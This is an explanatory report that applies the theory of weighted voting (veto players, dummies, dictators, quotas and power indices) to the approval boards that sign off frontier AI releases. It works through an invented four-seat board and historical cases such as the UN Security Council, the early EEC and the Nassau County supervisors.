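# Vetoes, dummies and dictators in the approval of frontier AI releases: what the theory of weighted voting predicts about review boards

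## What do "veto player", "dummy" and "dictator" mean when several people must approve a release?

The theory of weighted voting is a branch of game theory about committees whose members do not all count equally. At a shareholders' meeting, for example, a shareholder with more shares has more votes. In the United Nations Security Council, any one of five countries can stop a resolution that the other fourteen members support. Theorists have names for the extreme positions a member can hold. A *veto player* is a member whose yes is needed for any proposal to pass. A *dictator* is a member whose vote alone decides whether a proposal passes. A *dummy* is a member whose vote never changes the outcome.

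Before a company releases a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, several people or bodies usually have to consent, such as a chief executive, a safety officer, a committee of the board and perhaps a regulator. The company's *sign-off rule* determines which combinations of approvals are enough for release. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy requires approval from both the board of directors and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in certain special cases, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

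A person can take part in approving a release without being able to stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks AI companies who inside the organisation can stop a training run or a deployment, as opposed to recommending a stop or asking for a delay. It compares this to the poll before a rocket launch, where every station reports in turn and each has a veto. A single "no-go" holds the rocket on the pad, and the objector doesn't have to win an argument. A release meeting could give a veto to everyone, to one person or to nobody, and the list of people in the room would look the same. The theorists whose definitions follow write mostly about legislatures and councils, so applying those definitions to AI companies is original analysis.

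### Winning coalitions

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined the *simple game* in the 1940s. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, described it as a game in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent". A coalition is any set of approvers, even if they have made no agreement and never spoken to each other. It is *winning* if the proposal passes when its members, and nobody else, vote for it (Freixas and Kurz, 2013, *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power*).

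A simple game is a list of winning coalitions that meets three conditions. The coalition of everybody is on the list, and the empty coalition is not, since a release with no approvals fails. If a coalition is on the list, so is every larger coalition that contains it. This last condition, called monotonicity, excludes rules under which a release passes with three approvals but fails if a fourth person also approves.

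Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The topology of simple games*, describe the vote as a choice between an alternative and the status quo. From here on, "yes" means release, and the status quo is that the model stays unreleased. Voting no, abstaining and not responding therefore all have the same effect, which is one fewer yes.

A winning coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member makes it lose. A company could write down its whole sign-off rule by listing only the minimal winning coalitions because, by monotonicity, any coalition that contains one of them also wins.

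### A board with four seats

In a *weighted voting game*, each approver has a weight, and a coalition wins when its members' weights add up to at least a fixed number, the *quota*. Such a game is usually written as [quota; weights].

An invented board has four approvers, each referred to by their seat: safety, security, legal and product. Their weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the quota is 7, written [7; 4, 3, 2, 1]. Four approvers can form 16 coalitions, counting the empty one, and five of these reach the quota.

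| Approvers who say yes | Total weight | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security | 7 | Yes |
| Safety, legal, product | 7 | Yes |
| Safety, security, product | 8 | No |
| Safety, security, legal | 9 | No |
| All four | 10 | No |

Safety is in all five winning coalitions. Security, legal and product have a combined weight of 6, one short of the quota of 7, so they cannot approve a release without safety. Safety cannot approve one alone either, because its weight is only 4. It needs the support of either security or both legal and product.

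It is easy to read too much into the weights. Legal has twice the weight of product, yet the two are interchangeable on this board: safety plus either one of them falls short, safety plus both is enough, and once safety and security agree, neither makes any difference. The weights [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] produce exactly the same five winning coalitions. Freixas and Kurz (2014), in *The golden number and Fibonacci sequences in the design of voting structures*, have a starker pair. The games [3; 2, 1, 1] and [51; 50, 49, 1] are the same game, since in both of them the first player needs one of the other two and those two cannot win without the first. Somebody with 49 votes out of 100 is in the same position there as somebody with one. (Putting a number on such positions takes a power index, which is a separate subject.)

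Some sign-off rules cannot be expressed as weights and a quota. Suppose a company releases a model when the chief executive and the safety officer both agree, or when the board chair and an outside auditor both agree, while no other pair is enough. If this rule had weights, each of the two sufficient pairs would reach the quota, so the four weights would total at least twice the quota. But the chief executive and the board chair together fall short of the quota, as do the safety officer and the auditor, so the same four weights would also total less than twice the quota, which is a contradiction. Valentiner and Volić give this argument for an abstract game with the same structure. The company's rule is still a simple game, and the definitions of veto player, dummy and dictator apply to it unchanged. Nobody has a veto, because each of the two sufficient pairs can release a model without the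 other.

### How to test for each position

In a weighted game, an approver has a veto if everyone else's weights add up to less than the quota. Aziz (2008) states this test, along with several others, in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games*. On the four-seat board, the others total 6 without safety, 7 without security, 8 without legal and 9 without product. The quota is 7, so only safety has a veto. Security misses one by a single point, because a total equal to the quota wins.

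A dictator must have a veto and be able to reach the quota alone. Safety has a veto but can't reach the quota alone, so it isn't a dictator. If there is a dictator, everyone else is a dummy, because the only minimal winning coalition is the dictator alone. A board can therefore have several veto players but at most one dictator.

*A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting* (2011) uses a looser definition, in which a dictator is any player whose weight is at least the quota. The two definitions agree whenever the quota is more than half the total weight, because the other players then cannot reach it together. With a lower quota, they can differ. On a board with the rule [4; 4, 3, 2, 1], safety could release a model alone, but security and legal, with a combined weight of 5, could also release one over safety's objection. Theorists call an approver in safety's position a *passer*,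 meaning that the approver's yes is enough for release but a no does not necessarily stop it. A dictator in the strict sense is a passer who also has a veto.

An approver is a dummy if no minimal winning coalition includes that approver. Checking the minimal ones is enough because they include every approver who ever has a *swing*, meaning a case in which the approver's change of vote changes the outcome. Suppose product has a swing. Then some coalition wins with product and loses without it. We can remove the other members one at a time until removing any of those left would make the coalition lose. By monotonicity, removing product from any of these smaller coalitions would also make it lose, so we end with a minimal winning coalition that includes product. Conversely, any member of a minimal winning coalition has a swing there, because the coalition loses without that member.

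By this test the four-seat board has no dummy, although a different quota could create one. Even product, with a weight of 1, belongs to the minimal coalition with safety and legal. Freixas and Kurz, in their 2014 paper, give a real example of a dummy: Luxembourg in the early European Economic Community. Between 1958 and 1973 the Community's voting procedure amounted to [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], with weights of 4 for West Germany, France and Italy, 2 for the Netherlands and Belgium, and 1 for Luxembourg. Every weight except Luxembourg's is even, so the other five countries always produced an even total. Either that total was 12 or more and the proposal passed without Luxembourg, or it was 10 or less and Luxembourg could raise it to 11 at most. Luxembourg's vote could therefore never change the outcome.

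Identifying a dummy from the weights alone can be hard on a large board. A board with four seats has 16 possible coalitions, and one with fifteen has 32,768. Aziz cites a proof by Matsui and Matsui that the problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the number of approvers grows. If the minimal winning coalitions are already listed, the task is easy, because a dummy is a member who appears in none of them.

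### Five vetoes on the Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and Article 27 of the UN Charter, which the United Nations' *Voting System* page reproduces, gives each of them one vote, with no special weights. Decisions on anything other than procedure need nine affirmative votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

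The same rule can be written as a weighted vote without mentioning a veto. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) sets the quota at 39, with a weight of 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each of the ten other members. All five permanent members plus four others total 39 and win, but with only three others they total 38 and lose.

The weight of 7 comes from a short calculation. Let each permanent member have weight w and every other member weight 1. The five permanent members with four others must win, so the quota can be at most 5w + 4. Four permanent members with all ten others must lose, so the quota must be more than 4w + 10. Therefore 4w + 10 is less than 5w + 4, which means w is more than 6. The smallest whole number that works is 7, and the only whole-number quota that fits it is 39.

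The fifteen weights add up to 45. Without one permanent member the rest have 38, which is below 39, so each permanent member has a veto. Without one of the other ten members the rest have 44, so none of those ten has a veto. They are not dummies, however, because any four of them form a minimal winning coalition with the five permanent members. Nobody is a dictator, because the largest single weight is 7 and a decision needs 39.

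The weighted form is exact only if every member votes yes or no. In practice, a permanent member of the Council can abstain without blocking a resolution. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on the Council's procedure, mentions resolution 2504 of 2020, which passed with the yes of one permanent member while the other four abstained. In the weighted form, those votes would have totalled at most 17, and the resolution would have failed. The same discrepancy can arise in a company. If only a yes counts, a safety officer who says nothing by the deadline blocks the release. A company that treats silence as consent gives its safety officer a weaker veto, which works only if the officer objects in time.

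### When the vote is on halting

A coalition can block a release if the approvers outside it lack the numbers or voting weight to approve the release on their own. These blocking coalitions are the winning coalitions of a second game, which theorists call the *dual* of the original. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, interprets the original game as describing each coalition's capacity to approve and the dual as describing its capacity to block.

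On the four-seat board, a release fails when the yes votes total 6 or less. The weights add up to 10, so objectors need a combined weight of at least 4 to block a release, and the dual game is [4; 4, 3, 2, 1]. In their 2013 paper, Freixas and Kurz give the general formula for whole-number weights: if the total weight is T and the quota for release is q, the weights stay the same and the quota for blocking is T − q + 1. Safety can halt a release alone, and security can halt one with either legal or product. Legal and product cannot halt one together because their combined weight is only 3.

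The board's 16 coalitions fall into three groups. The five winning coalitions can either release a model or stop a release. Six others can stop a release but cannot approve one: safety alone, safety with legal, safety with product, security with legal, security with product, and security, legal and product together. The remaining five can do neither: security alone, legal alone, product alone, legal with product, and the empty coalition.

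When the question changes from whether to approve a release to whether to halt it, a veto player becomes a passer, as Freixas and Kurz note in their 2014 paper, while dummies and dictators stay what they were. If no release can pass without the safety approver's yes, that approver's objection alone is enough to halt one. An approver who never affects whether a release passes never affects whether it fails, and a dictator decides the outcome in both cases. Similarly, in an American jury, an example that Valentiner and Volić mention, each juror has a veto over a conviction and can therefore prevent one alone.

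In a game Abe uses, one player needs the agreement of any one colleague, and the colleagues can do nothing without that player. This might fit a company with a strong chief executive, where a release would need approval from the chief executive and at least one other person. The chief executive could block a release alone, but the colleagues could block it only if they all refused.

A quota set for release votes has a different effect when the board votes on withdrawal. Suppose the model is already public, somebody proposes to withdraw it, and the company lets the four-seat board decide with the old quota of 7. The status quo is now that the model stays available, and a yes is a vote to take it down. Safety can no longer halt the model alone, and its veto now applies to the withdrawal. Security, legal and product could all want the model gone and still fail, with 6 votes out of 10. To keep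 safety's power to halt alone, the company would have to set the quota for withdrawal at 4. Any rule for a vote to halt must therefore be converted before it is compared with a rule for a vote to release, and the same formula works in that direction. If halting takes 7 of the 10 votes, then 4 are enough to keep the model available.

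## How does the quota decide who has a veto and whose vote is worthless?

A company that wants more agreement before a release can raise the quota without changing anyone's weight. On the four-seat board, where safety has 4 votes, security 3, legal 2 and product 1, raising the quota one point at a time from 6 to 10 produces five different rules.

| Quota | Minimal winning coalitions | Veto players | Dummies |
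|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Safety and security; safety and legal; security, legal and product | None | None |
| 7 | Safety and security; safety, legal and product | Safety | None |
| 8 | Safety, security and legal; safety, security and product | Safety, security | None |
| 9 | Safety, security and legal | Safety, security, legal | Product |
| 10 | All four | All four | None |

As the quota rises, approvers gain vetoes in order of weight, heaviest first. An approver has a veto when the others cannot reach the quota without them, so the lowest quota that gives an approver a veto is the total weight, minus the approver's own weight, plus 1. With a total of 10, that quota is 7 for safety, 8 for security, 9 for legal and 10 for product. Raising the quota further never removes a veto, because a group that could not reach the old quota cannot reach a higher one.

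Dummies, by contrast, can appear and disappear as the quota rises. Product's vote matters with only one pair of colleagues at each of the lower quotas: security and legal at 6, safety and legal at 7, and safety and security at 8. At 9 its vote never matters, and at 10 it can stop any release. A company that raises its quota from 8 to 9 out of caution therefore removes all of product's influence, while one more point would give product the same veto as safety.

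An approver's vote changes the outcome only when the others' yes votes fall short of the quota by no more than that approver's weight. Product has a weight of 1, so at a quota of 9 its vote matters only if the others' yes votes total exactly 8. Safety, security and legal can produce totals of 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, but not 8, so product's vote never changes the outcome.

On some boards, an approver can stop being a dummy and then become one again as the quota rises. Suppose three senior approvers have 3 votes each and a junior one has 1. At a quota of 6, any two seniors can release a model, so the junior is a dummy. At 7, two seniors are one vote short, so the junior's vote can decide the outcome. At 8 or 9, a release needs all three seniors and the junior is a dummy again. At 10, a release needs every vote, so the junior has a veto.

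### Quotas of half the votes or less

The table starts at a quota of 6 because that is the lowest whole number above half the total weight. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Weighted Voting* tells students to keep the quota above half because otherwise both sides of a vote can reach it. In its example, the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the quota is 3, so both sides reach the quota if the first member votes yes and the other two vote no.

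A quota of 5 would have this defect on the four-seat board, where safety and product have 5 votes between them, and so do security and legal. A single release vote would still have a clear result, because 5 yes votes are enough, whatever the votes against. But safety and product could vote to release a model on Monday, and security and legal could vote to withdraw it on Tuesday, both within the rules. A quota above half the total prevents this, because two groups with no member in common would together need more votes than exist.

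Low quotas are still useful in the theory because each one is the blocking quota of a high one, meaning the number of votes needed to block a release. On the four-seat board, a quota of 9 has a blocking quota of 2, and product is a dummy at both quotas. Several of the theorems below come from proofs about very low quotas that no real board would adopt, and this correspondence turns them into statements about quotas above half.

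### Luxembourg's single vote

The same kind of gap made Luxembourg a dummy in the Council of Ministers of the early European Economic Community, which used the rule [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. Luxembourg's single vote could matter only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

Luxembourg would have been powerless at every even quota and had some influence at every odd one, because the other five members' votes could add up to any even number from 0 to 16 but never to an odd number. If the treaty had required 13 of the 17 votes instead of 12, for example, West Germany, France and Italy would together have been one vote short, and Luxembourg could have supplied it. A quota of 11 would also have given Luxembourg some influence.

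Textbooks often stop there, but *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that Article 148 of the Community's founding treaty contained two weighted rules. When the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, 12 votes were enough. For other weighted decisions, the 12 votes also had to come from at least four of the six countries. West Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but were only three countries, so under this second rule Luxembourg could supply the fourth yes they needed. This was the only combination in which Luxembourg's vote mattered, but one is enough for a country not to be a dummy.

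Luxembourg also had vetoes that do not show up in the weights. The Council needed unanimity to amend a Commission proposal, so Luxembourg could block any change to a proposal even when its vote could not affect whether the proposal was adopted. According to CVCE (2006), a research centre on European integration, a large number of Council decisions required unanimity until December 1965. France then resisted the planned move to majority voting and stayed away from the Council for seven months. The Luxembourg Compromise, which ended the boycott, obliged the members to keep negotiating whenever a country's vital interests were at stake. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* describes the result as an informal veto for each member.

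The same article covers the hypothetical case in which Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted as a bloc, which is plausible given their close economic union. If any two of the three could decide how the bloc cast its 5 votes, Luxembourg would have had the same influence as each of its larger neighbours.

Luxembourg was therefore a dummy for one kind of decision under one rule, assuming that countries voted separately. Similarly, an approver on a review board might be a dummy in votes on a release but hold a veto over changes to its conditions, if the company requires unanimity for those changes.

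### How far the quota can move one approver's power

Approvers can have many degrees of influence between a veto and none at all, and theorists measure them with power indices. Most work on the choice of quota uses the *Shapley–Shubik index*. It assumes that approvers say yes one at a time in a random order, and an approver's index is the share of orders in which that approver's yes is the one that reaches the quota. The approvers on the four-seat board can say yes in 24 different orders, and the number of orders that each approver decides changes with the quota as follows.

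| Quota | Safety | Security | Legal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Raising the quota from 8 to 9 quadruples legal's power and reduces product's to zero. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) calls the effect of the quota at fixed weights "highly erratic", and legal's column (6, 2, 2, 8, 6) is an example.

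Each approver's number in the table is highest at that approver's veto threshold: 7 for safety, 8 for security, 9 for legal and 10 for product. Zick, Skopalik and Elkind proved in *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota in Weighted Voting* that this holds on every board. Their proof uses the mirror-image quota, which equals the approver's own weight. Suppose an approver has 3 votes. At a quota of 3, this approver decides an order whenever the earlier approvers' votes total 0, 1 or 2. At a quota of 8, those votes must total 5, 6 or 7, a higher window of the same width. The proof takes each order in the higher window and moves the first few approvers, just enough to total 5 or more votes, to right behind the approver in question. Those still in front then total 2 or less. Different orders in the higher window always become different orders in the lowest one, so no window can contain more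 orders than the lowest.

An approver is often weakest when the quota is just one point below the level that would give it a veto. Legal decides the fewest orders, 2, at a quota of 8 and the most, 8, at a quota of 9. In one example that Zick and colleagues computed, 20 members had 439 votes in total, and a member with 23 votes was weakest at a quota of 24 and strongest at 23. The equivalent quotas above half are 416, where that member is weakest, and 417, where it is strongest.

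This is only a tendency. For the heaviest approvers, unanimity is usually worse, because it gives every member equal power, and on the four-seat board safety is weakest at a quota of 10. Zick and colleagues generated 300 boards of thirty members with random weights and compared the two candidates for worst quota with every other quota. Their rule of thumb is that the quota just below the veto threshold is worst for the lightest 70 to 80 per cent of members, and unanimity is worst for the rest. When the weights were tightly clustered, one of these two quotas nearly always gave a member the least power. When the weights were more spread out, another quota often gave the member less, but on average not much less.

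In *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games*, Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues worked out the most that changing the quota can change one member's power. No member has a higher power index than a heavier member, and the indices add up to 1. The second-lightest of four approvers can therefore have an index of at most one third, because the two heavier approvers each have at least as much power. With suitable weights, one quota gives that approver a third and another makes the same approver a dummy, so the largest possible change is one third. In general, the change for the i-th lightest of n members is at most 1/(n − i + 1). The exception is the heaviest member, who always has at least an equal share, 1/n, and so can lose at most 1 − 1/n.

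For four approvers, the limits are a quarter for the lightest, then a third, a half, and three quarters for the heaviest. A board with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 reaches all of them at quotas above half:

- At 8, the heaviest approver is a dictator and the other three are dummies.
- At 12, the two heaviest approvers both have vetoes and the other two are dummies.
- At 14, only the lightest is a dummy.
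- At 15, all four have equal power.

The *Banzhaf index* is instead the probability that an approver's vote changes the outcome if everyone else votes yes or no at random. Zuckerman and colleagues' limits for this index, again with four approvers, are three eighths for the lightest, a half for each of the middle two and seven eighths for the heaviest.

### Can weights still predict power?

A company might still want a quota that gives more power to approvers with more weight. Zuckerman and colleagues proved that for any approver, some quota makes that approver strictly more powerful than everyone with less weight, and the approver's veto threshold is such a quota. But a single quota may not do this for every approver at once. No quota does on the four-seat board, because every row of the table above has at least one tie.

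Even if the four seats all had different weights, two of them would be interchangeable. Béal, Deschamps and colleagues (2021), in *Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games*, report that this is always true with three or four voters. With five seats a full ranking becomes possible, for example under [9; 5, 4, 3, 2, 1]. But Zuckerman and colleagues proved that if the weights are so far apart that each approver outweighs all the lighter ones combined, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1, two of the three lightest are interchangeable at every quota, however many seats the board has.

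Weight does predict power on average. With a random quota, each member's expected Shapley–Shubik index is proportional to that member's weight. Zick's *On Random Quotas and Proportional Representation in Weighted Voting Games* starts from this known result. On the four-seat board, safety decides 40 per cent of the orders on average over the five quotas in the table, security 30, legal 20 and product 10. These averages exactly match their shares of the votes, although no member's power does so at any single quota.

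Members' power follows their share of the weight more closely in large bodies. On Zick and colleagues' random boards of thirty, most members' power stayed near their share over a wide range of quotas around half, although this was less true of the heaviest members. However, *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (2014), which studies weights that arise from handing out votes at random, concludes that changes to the quota matter "even when weights are nearly identical". A release board with four or five seats is too small to rely on power matching weight, so its members can learn little from their weights until they know the quota.

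### How hard it is to find the right quota

Zuckerman and colleagues treat the choice of quota as a form of manipulation. Their example is an election authority that wants to deny an extremist party influence in parliament. An executive who finds one reviewer inconvenient could likewise look for a quota that makes that reviewer a dummy.

If the other approvers are ordered from lightest to heaviest, some quota makes the target a dummy exactly when one of them weighs more than the target and all the approvers earlier in the order combined. That approver's weight is such a quota, and so is its mirror image.

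On the four-seat board, legal has 2 votes to product's 1, so product is a dummy at a quota of 2 and at its mirror, 9. To test legal, we take the other members from fewest votes to most and compare each with legal plus the members already checked. Product has 1 vote against legal's 2, security has 3 against 3 for legal and product together, and safety has 4 against 6 for the other three. No member outweighs the group it is compared with, so no quota can make legal a dummy. The method needs only a few additions even for a large board, which is surprising because deciding whether a member is a dummy at one given quota can be very slow.

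Other versions of the problem vary a lot in difficulty:

| Task | Difficulty when the board may be large |
|---|---|
| Find a quota that makes a given approver a dummy, if one exists | Easy |
| Find the quota that gives an approver the lowest Banzhaf index | Easy |
| Find the quota that gives an approver the highest Shapley–Shubik index | Easy |
| Decide whether the present quota already gives the highest or lowest Shapley–Shubik index | coNP-hard |
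| Decide which of two quotas gives an approver more power, on either index | PP-complete |
| Find the quota that gives an approver the lowest Shapley–Shubik index | Left open by Zick and colleagues |

No known method solves the hard tasks in the table quickly in every case. PP-complete problems typically require comparing two numbers of solutions, and researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete ones, where finding a single solution is enough. Finding the best quota is easy because it only requires computing the veto threshold, but checking whether the present quota is just as good requires comparing the approver's power under both, and power takes long to compute. This comparison is PP-complete even when the two quotas differ by 1.

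This difficulty would not protect a reviewer on an ordinary board. Zuckerman and colleagues point out that known methods compute both indices quickly when the weights are small numbers, and a board with ten seats has only 1,024 coalitions. *Analyzing Power in Weighted Voting Games with Super-Increasing Weights* gives exact formulas for the Shapley–Shubik index that also work for larger boards, provided each member outweighs all the lighter ones combined. Both the reviewer and anyone who wanted to sideline them could try every quota on a laptop.

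### How often boards have a dummy

A board can also end up with a dummy by accident. Barthélémy, Lepelley and Martin (2011), in *On the Likelihood of Dummy players in Weighted Majority Games*, calculated the probability of this for bodies with few members and found it "surprisingly high". Earlier research on how the quota affects that probability covered bodies of three to five members, and Barthélémy and Martin (2020), in *Dummy players and the quota in weighted voting games*, extended it to bodies of up to fifteen.

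The share of possible voting rules that include a dummy falls as boards grow, which gives a rough idea of why size matters. Many combinations of weights and quota amount to the same rule. For quotas above half, Boratyn and colleagues list 5 different rules for three members, 14 for four, 62 for five, 566 for six and 11,971 for seven. Every rule with a dummy is a rule for one fewer member with a powerless seat added, so 5 of the 14 rules for four members have a dummy, or 36 per cent. The share is 23 per cent for five members (14 of 62) and below 5 per cent for seven. These shares are not probabilities, because some rules correspond to far more combinations of weights than others.

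On a board like the invented one, there are nine ways to divide 10 votes among four approvers so that everybody gets at least one, ignoring who gets which share. At each quota from 6 to 9, three of the nine divisions produce a dummy, though not the same three each time. At a quota of 10, none does. Seven of the nine have a dummy at one or more of these quotas. The two that never do are 4, 2, 2, 2 and 3, 3, 2, 2, the only divisions in which everybody has at least two votes.

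## How is a reviewer's power measured?

With a quota of 7 on the four-seat board, neither security nor product has a veto and neither is a dummy, but security's vote matters more often. The most direct measure of power counts each approver's swings across all the combinations of votes the others could cast. With n approvers, the other n − 1 can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so an approver with s swings has

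*Banzhaf measure* = s / 2ⁿ⁻¹

For each approver on the four-seat board, the other three can vote in eight ways. Safety has 5 swings, security 3, and legal and product 1 each, so dividing by eight gives Banzhaf measures of 0.625, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125.

This is the probability of a swing when everyone votes by coin toss. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) also interpret it as the price of controlling a vote in *A Priori Voting Power*. Suppose someone will gain £1 million if a release passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows the rule but nothing about the approvers. Control of safety's vote would be worth up to £625,000 to them, and control of product's up to £125,000.

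Lionel Penrose, a British medical researcher, derived the measure in 1946 from how often a voter is on the winning side. When votes are coin tosses, even a dummy is on the winning side half the time, so Penrose subtracted one half from this frequency and doubled the result, which gives the Banzhaf measure. On the four-seat board, product agrees with the outcome in 9 cases out of 16, so its measure is one in eight, which is the share of cases its vote decides. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented the idea in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work, according to *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the subject by Felsenthal and Machover (2004).

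Textbooks often divide each approver's swings by the total for all approvers, so that the results add up to 1. The four-seat board has 10 swings in all, so the shares are 5/10, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10. Writers use "Banzhaf index" for both this fraction and the probability, so this report calls the probability the Banzhaf measure and the fraction the Banzhaf share.

The Shapley–Shubik index, which counts the orders of voting that each approver decides, also follows from the swings, but it gives them different weights. Its formula is

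φ = Σ (k − 1)! (n − k)! / n!

The sum runs over the winning coalitions that would lose without the approver, and k is the number of members in each. With four approvers, a swing in a coalition of two or three counts for 2/24, and a swing in the coalition of all four counts for 6/24. Safety has four swings of the smaller value and one of the larger, for a total of 14/24. Security has 6/24, and legal and product have 2/24 each. Safety's share is higher than on Banzhaf's count because only safety can make the coalition of all four lose by leaving it.

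The two indices also rest on different ideas of power. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish influence over the outcome, which the Banzhaf measure captures, from a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide, which is the basis of the Shapley–Shubik index. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most committees have no prize to divide and instead decide on an action that "carries its own consequences" for everyone. A model release fits Coleman's description, since any harm from it also affects the reviewers who voted no.

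The prize view also misses changes that affect every member equally. In a committee of three equal members, each has a Shapley–Shubik index of one third under both majority rule and unanimity. Each member's Banzhaf measure falls from a half under majority rule to a quarter under unanimity, because a member's vote then matters only if both of the others say yes.

### A bigger share of less power

Banzhaf shares can hide such a change too. The table lists the approvers in the order safety, security, legal, product.

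| Quota | Vote patterns that pass | Swings | Banzhaf shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 of 16 | 5, 3, 3, 1 | 5/12, 3/12, 3/12, 1/12 |
| 7 | 5 of 16 | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 5/10, 3/10, 1/10, 1/10 |
| 8 | 3 of 16 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 |
| 9 | 2 of 16 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 10 | 1 of 16 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

Product has one swing at a quota of 6 and one at a quota of 10, but its Banzhaf share is three times as large at 10. Its share grew only because the others lost swings, with safety going from 5 to 1. Felsenthal and Machover warn that Banzhaf shares can be used to compare members only under the same rule, and that comparing two rules requires the Banzhaf measure itself. They admit that they compared shares across rules in their earlier work.

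### The power to prevent and the power to initiate

The count of swings has a blind spot of its own. At a quota of 10 product can stop any release, and at a quota of 6 it can stop hardly any, but its Banzhaf measure is 1/8 in both cases. Coleman's 1971 paper separated the two directions in which a vote can matter. If W is the number of winning coalitions, then

- the board's power to act is W / 2ⁿ;
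- an approver's *power to prevent* is s / W;
- an approver's *power to initiate* is s / (2ⁿ − W).

An approver's power to prevent is the fraction of passing vote patterns that would fail if the approver switched to no. An approver's power to initiate is the fraction of failing patterns that would pass if the approver switched to yes. At a quota of 7, five patterns pass and eleven fail.

| Approver | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
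|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5/5 | 5/11 |
| Security | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| Legal | 1/5 | 1/11 |
| Product | 1/5 | 1/11 |

A veto player always has a power to prevent of 1. A dummy has 0 for both power to prevent and power to initiate, and a dictator has 1 for both. The Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of the two, so it doesn't show how they differ. When the quota rises from 6 to 10, product's power to prevent rises from 1/7 to 1 and its power to initiate falls from 1/9 to 1/15, but its Banzhaf measure is 1/8 at both quotas.

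The separate measures are more useful for release decisions, because stopping a dangerous model and getting a delayed one released are different tasks. A company that wants a strong safety reviewer presumably wants one who can stop a dangerous model. On the four-seat board, the safety reviewer's power to prevent reaches its maximum at a quota of 7. Raising the quota from 7 to 10 adds nothing to that power and cuts the reviewer's power to initiate from 5/11 to 1/15. The board's power to act also falls, from 7/16 at a quota of 6 to 1/16 at 10.

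### Nassau County's supervisors

In the early 1960s the US Supreme Court ruled that each person's vote should be worth as close to the same as possible. A county could comply without redrawing its districts by giving the representatives of larger towns more votes. Banzhaf's 1965 article, *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, argued against this method.

The best-known example, which Lumen Learning's course page on weighted voting also uses, is the board of supervisors of Nassau County, on Long Island. In 1964 a measure needed 58 of the board's 115 votes to pass. The town of Hempstead had two supervisors with 31 votes each, Oyster Bay had 28 votes, North Hempstead 21, and Long Beach and Glen Cove 2 each. Any two of the three supervisors with the most votes had at least 59 between them and could pass a measure. Any one of those three had at most 56 votes even with the support of all three other supervisors,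 which was too few. North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove were therefore dummies, although North Hempstead alone held 18 per cent of the votes.

The county charter also barred any town's supervisors from casting more than half of the total vote. In 1970 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, put Hempstead's share at 49.6 per cent, according to *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board*, a later federal ruling, which matches 57 votes out of 115. If the two Hempstead supervisors could cast only 57 votes, they were one short of the quota, and even Glen Cove could have supplied the missing vote. As with Luxembourg, whether the small members were dummies depends on a second rule that the weights do not show.

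The US District Court for the Eastern District of New York recounts in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993) how the courts first adopted Banzhaf's idea and then dropped it. In 1967 the Court of Appeals, ruling on two other counties, held that a legislator's power was the ability to cast a decisive vote, and that this power had to match the population represented. A plan would be invalid if it made it "mathematically impossible" for some legislator ever to cast a decisive vote, or if it gave 60 per cent of the votes to the representative of 60 per cent of the people, because that person would decide everything. Counties that wanted weighted voting had to produce computer analyses to defend it.

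The court rejected Nassau's existing plan in 1970 because Hempstead had most of the county's people but less than half of the votes. The county's next plan gave Hempstead 70 votes out of 130 and set the quota at 71. A trial judge struck it down, but in 1973 the Court of Appeals upheld it, partly because each municipality's Banzhaf share was within four percentage points of its share of the population.

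By 1982 the rule was [65; 30, 28, 22, 15, 7, 6]. An expert for the residents who later sued the county counted 15, 13, 11, 9, 3 and 1 swings for the six supervisors, out of a possible 32 each. Long Beach had 3 swings with 7 votes, while Glen Cove had 1 swing with 6 votes. For decisions that needed 72 votes, Oyster Bay and North Hempstead had 9 swings each, although Oyster Bay had 22 votes and North Hempstead had 15.

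The residents also pointed out that Hempstead's two supervisors nearly always voted together, as a party bloc. Together they had 58 votes and needed 7 more, which Oyster Bay, North Hempstead or Long Beach could each supply, but Glen Cove, with 6, could not. Glen Cove's single swing depended on the two Hempstead supervisors disagreeing. If they always voted together, Glen Cove was a dummy and Hempstead had a veto.

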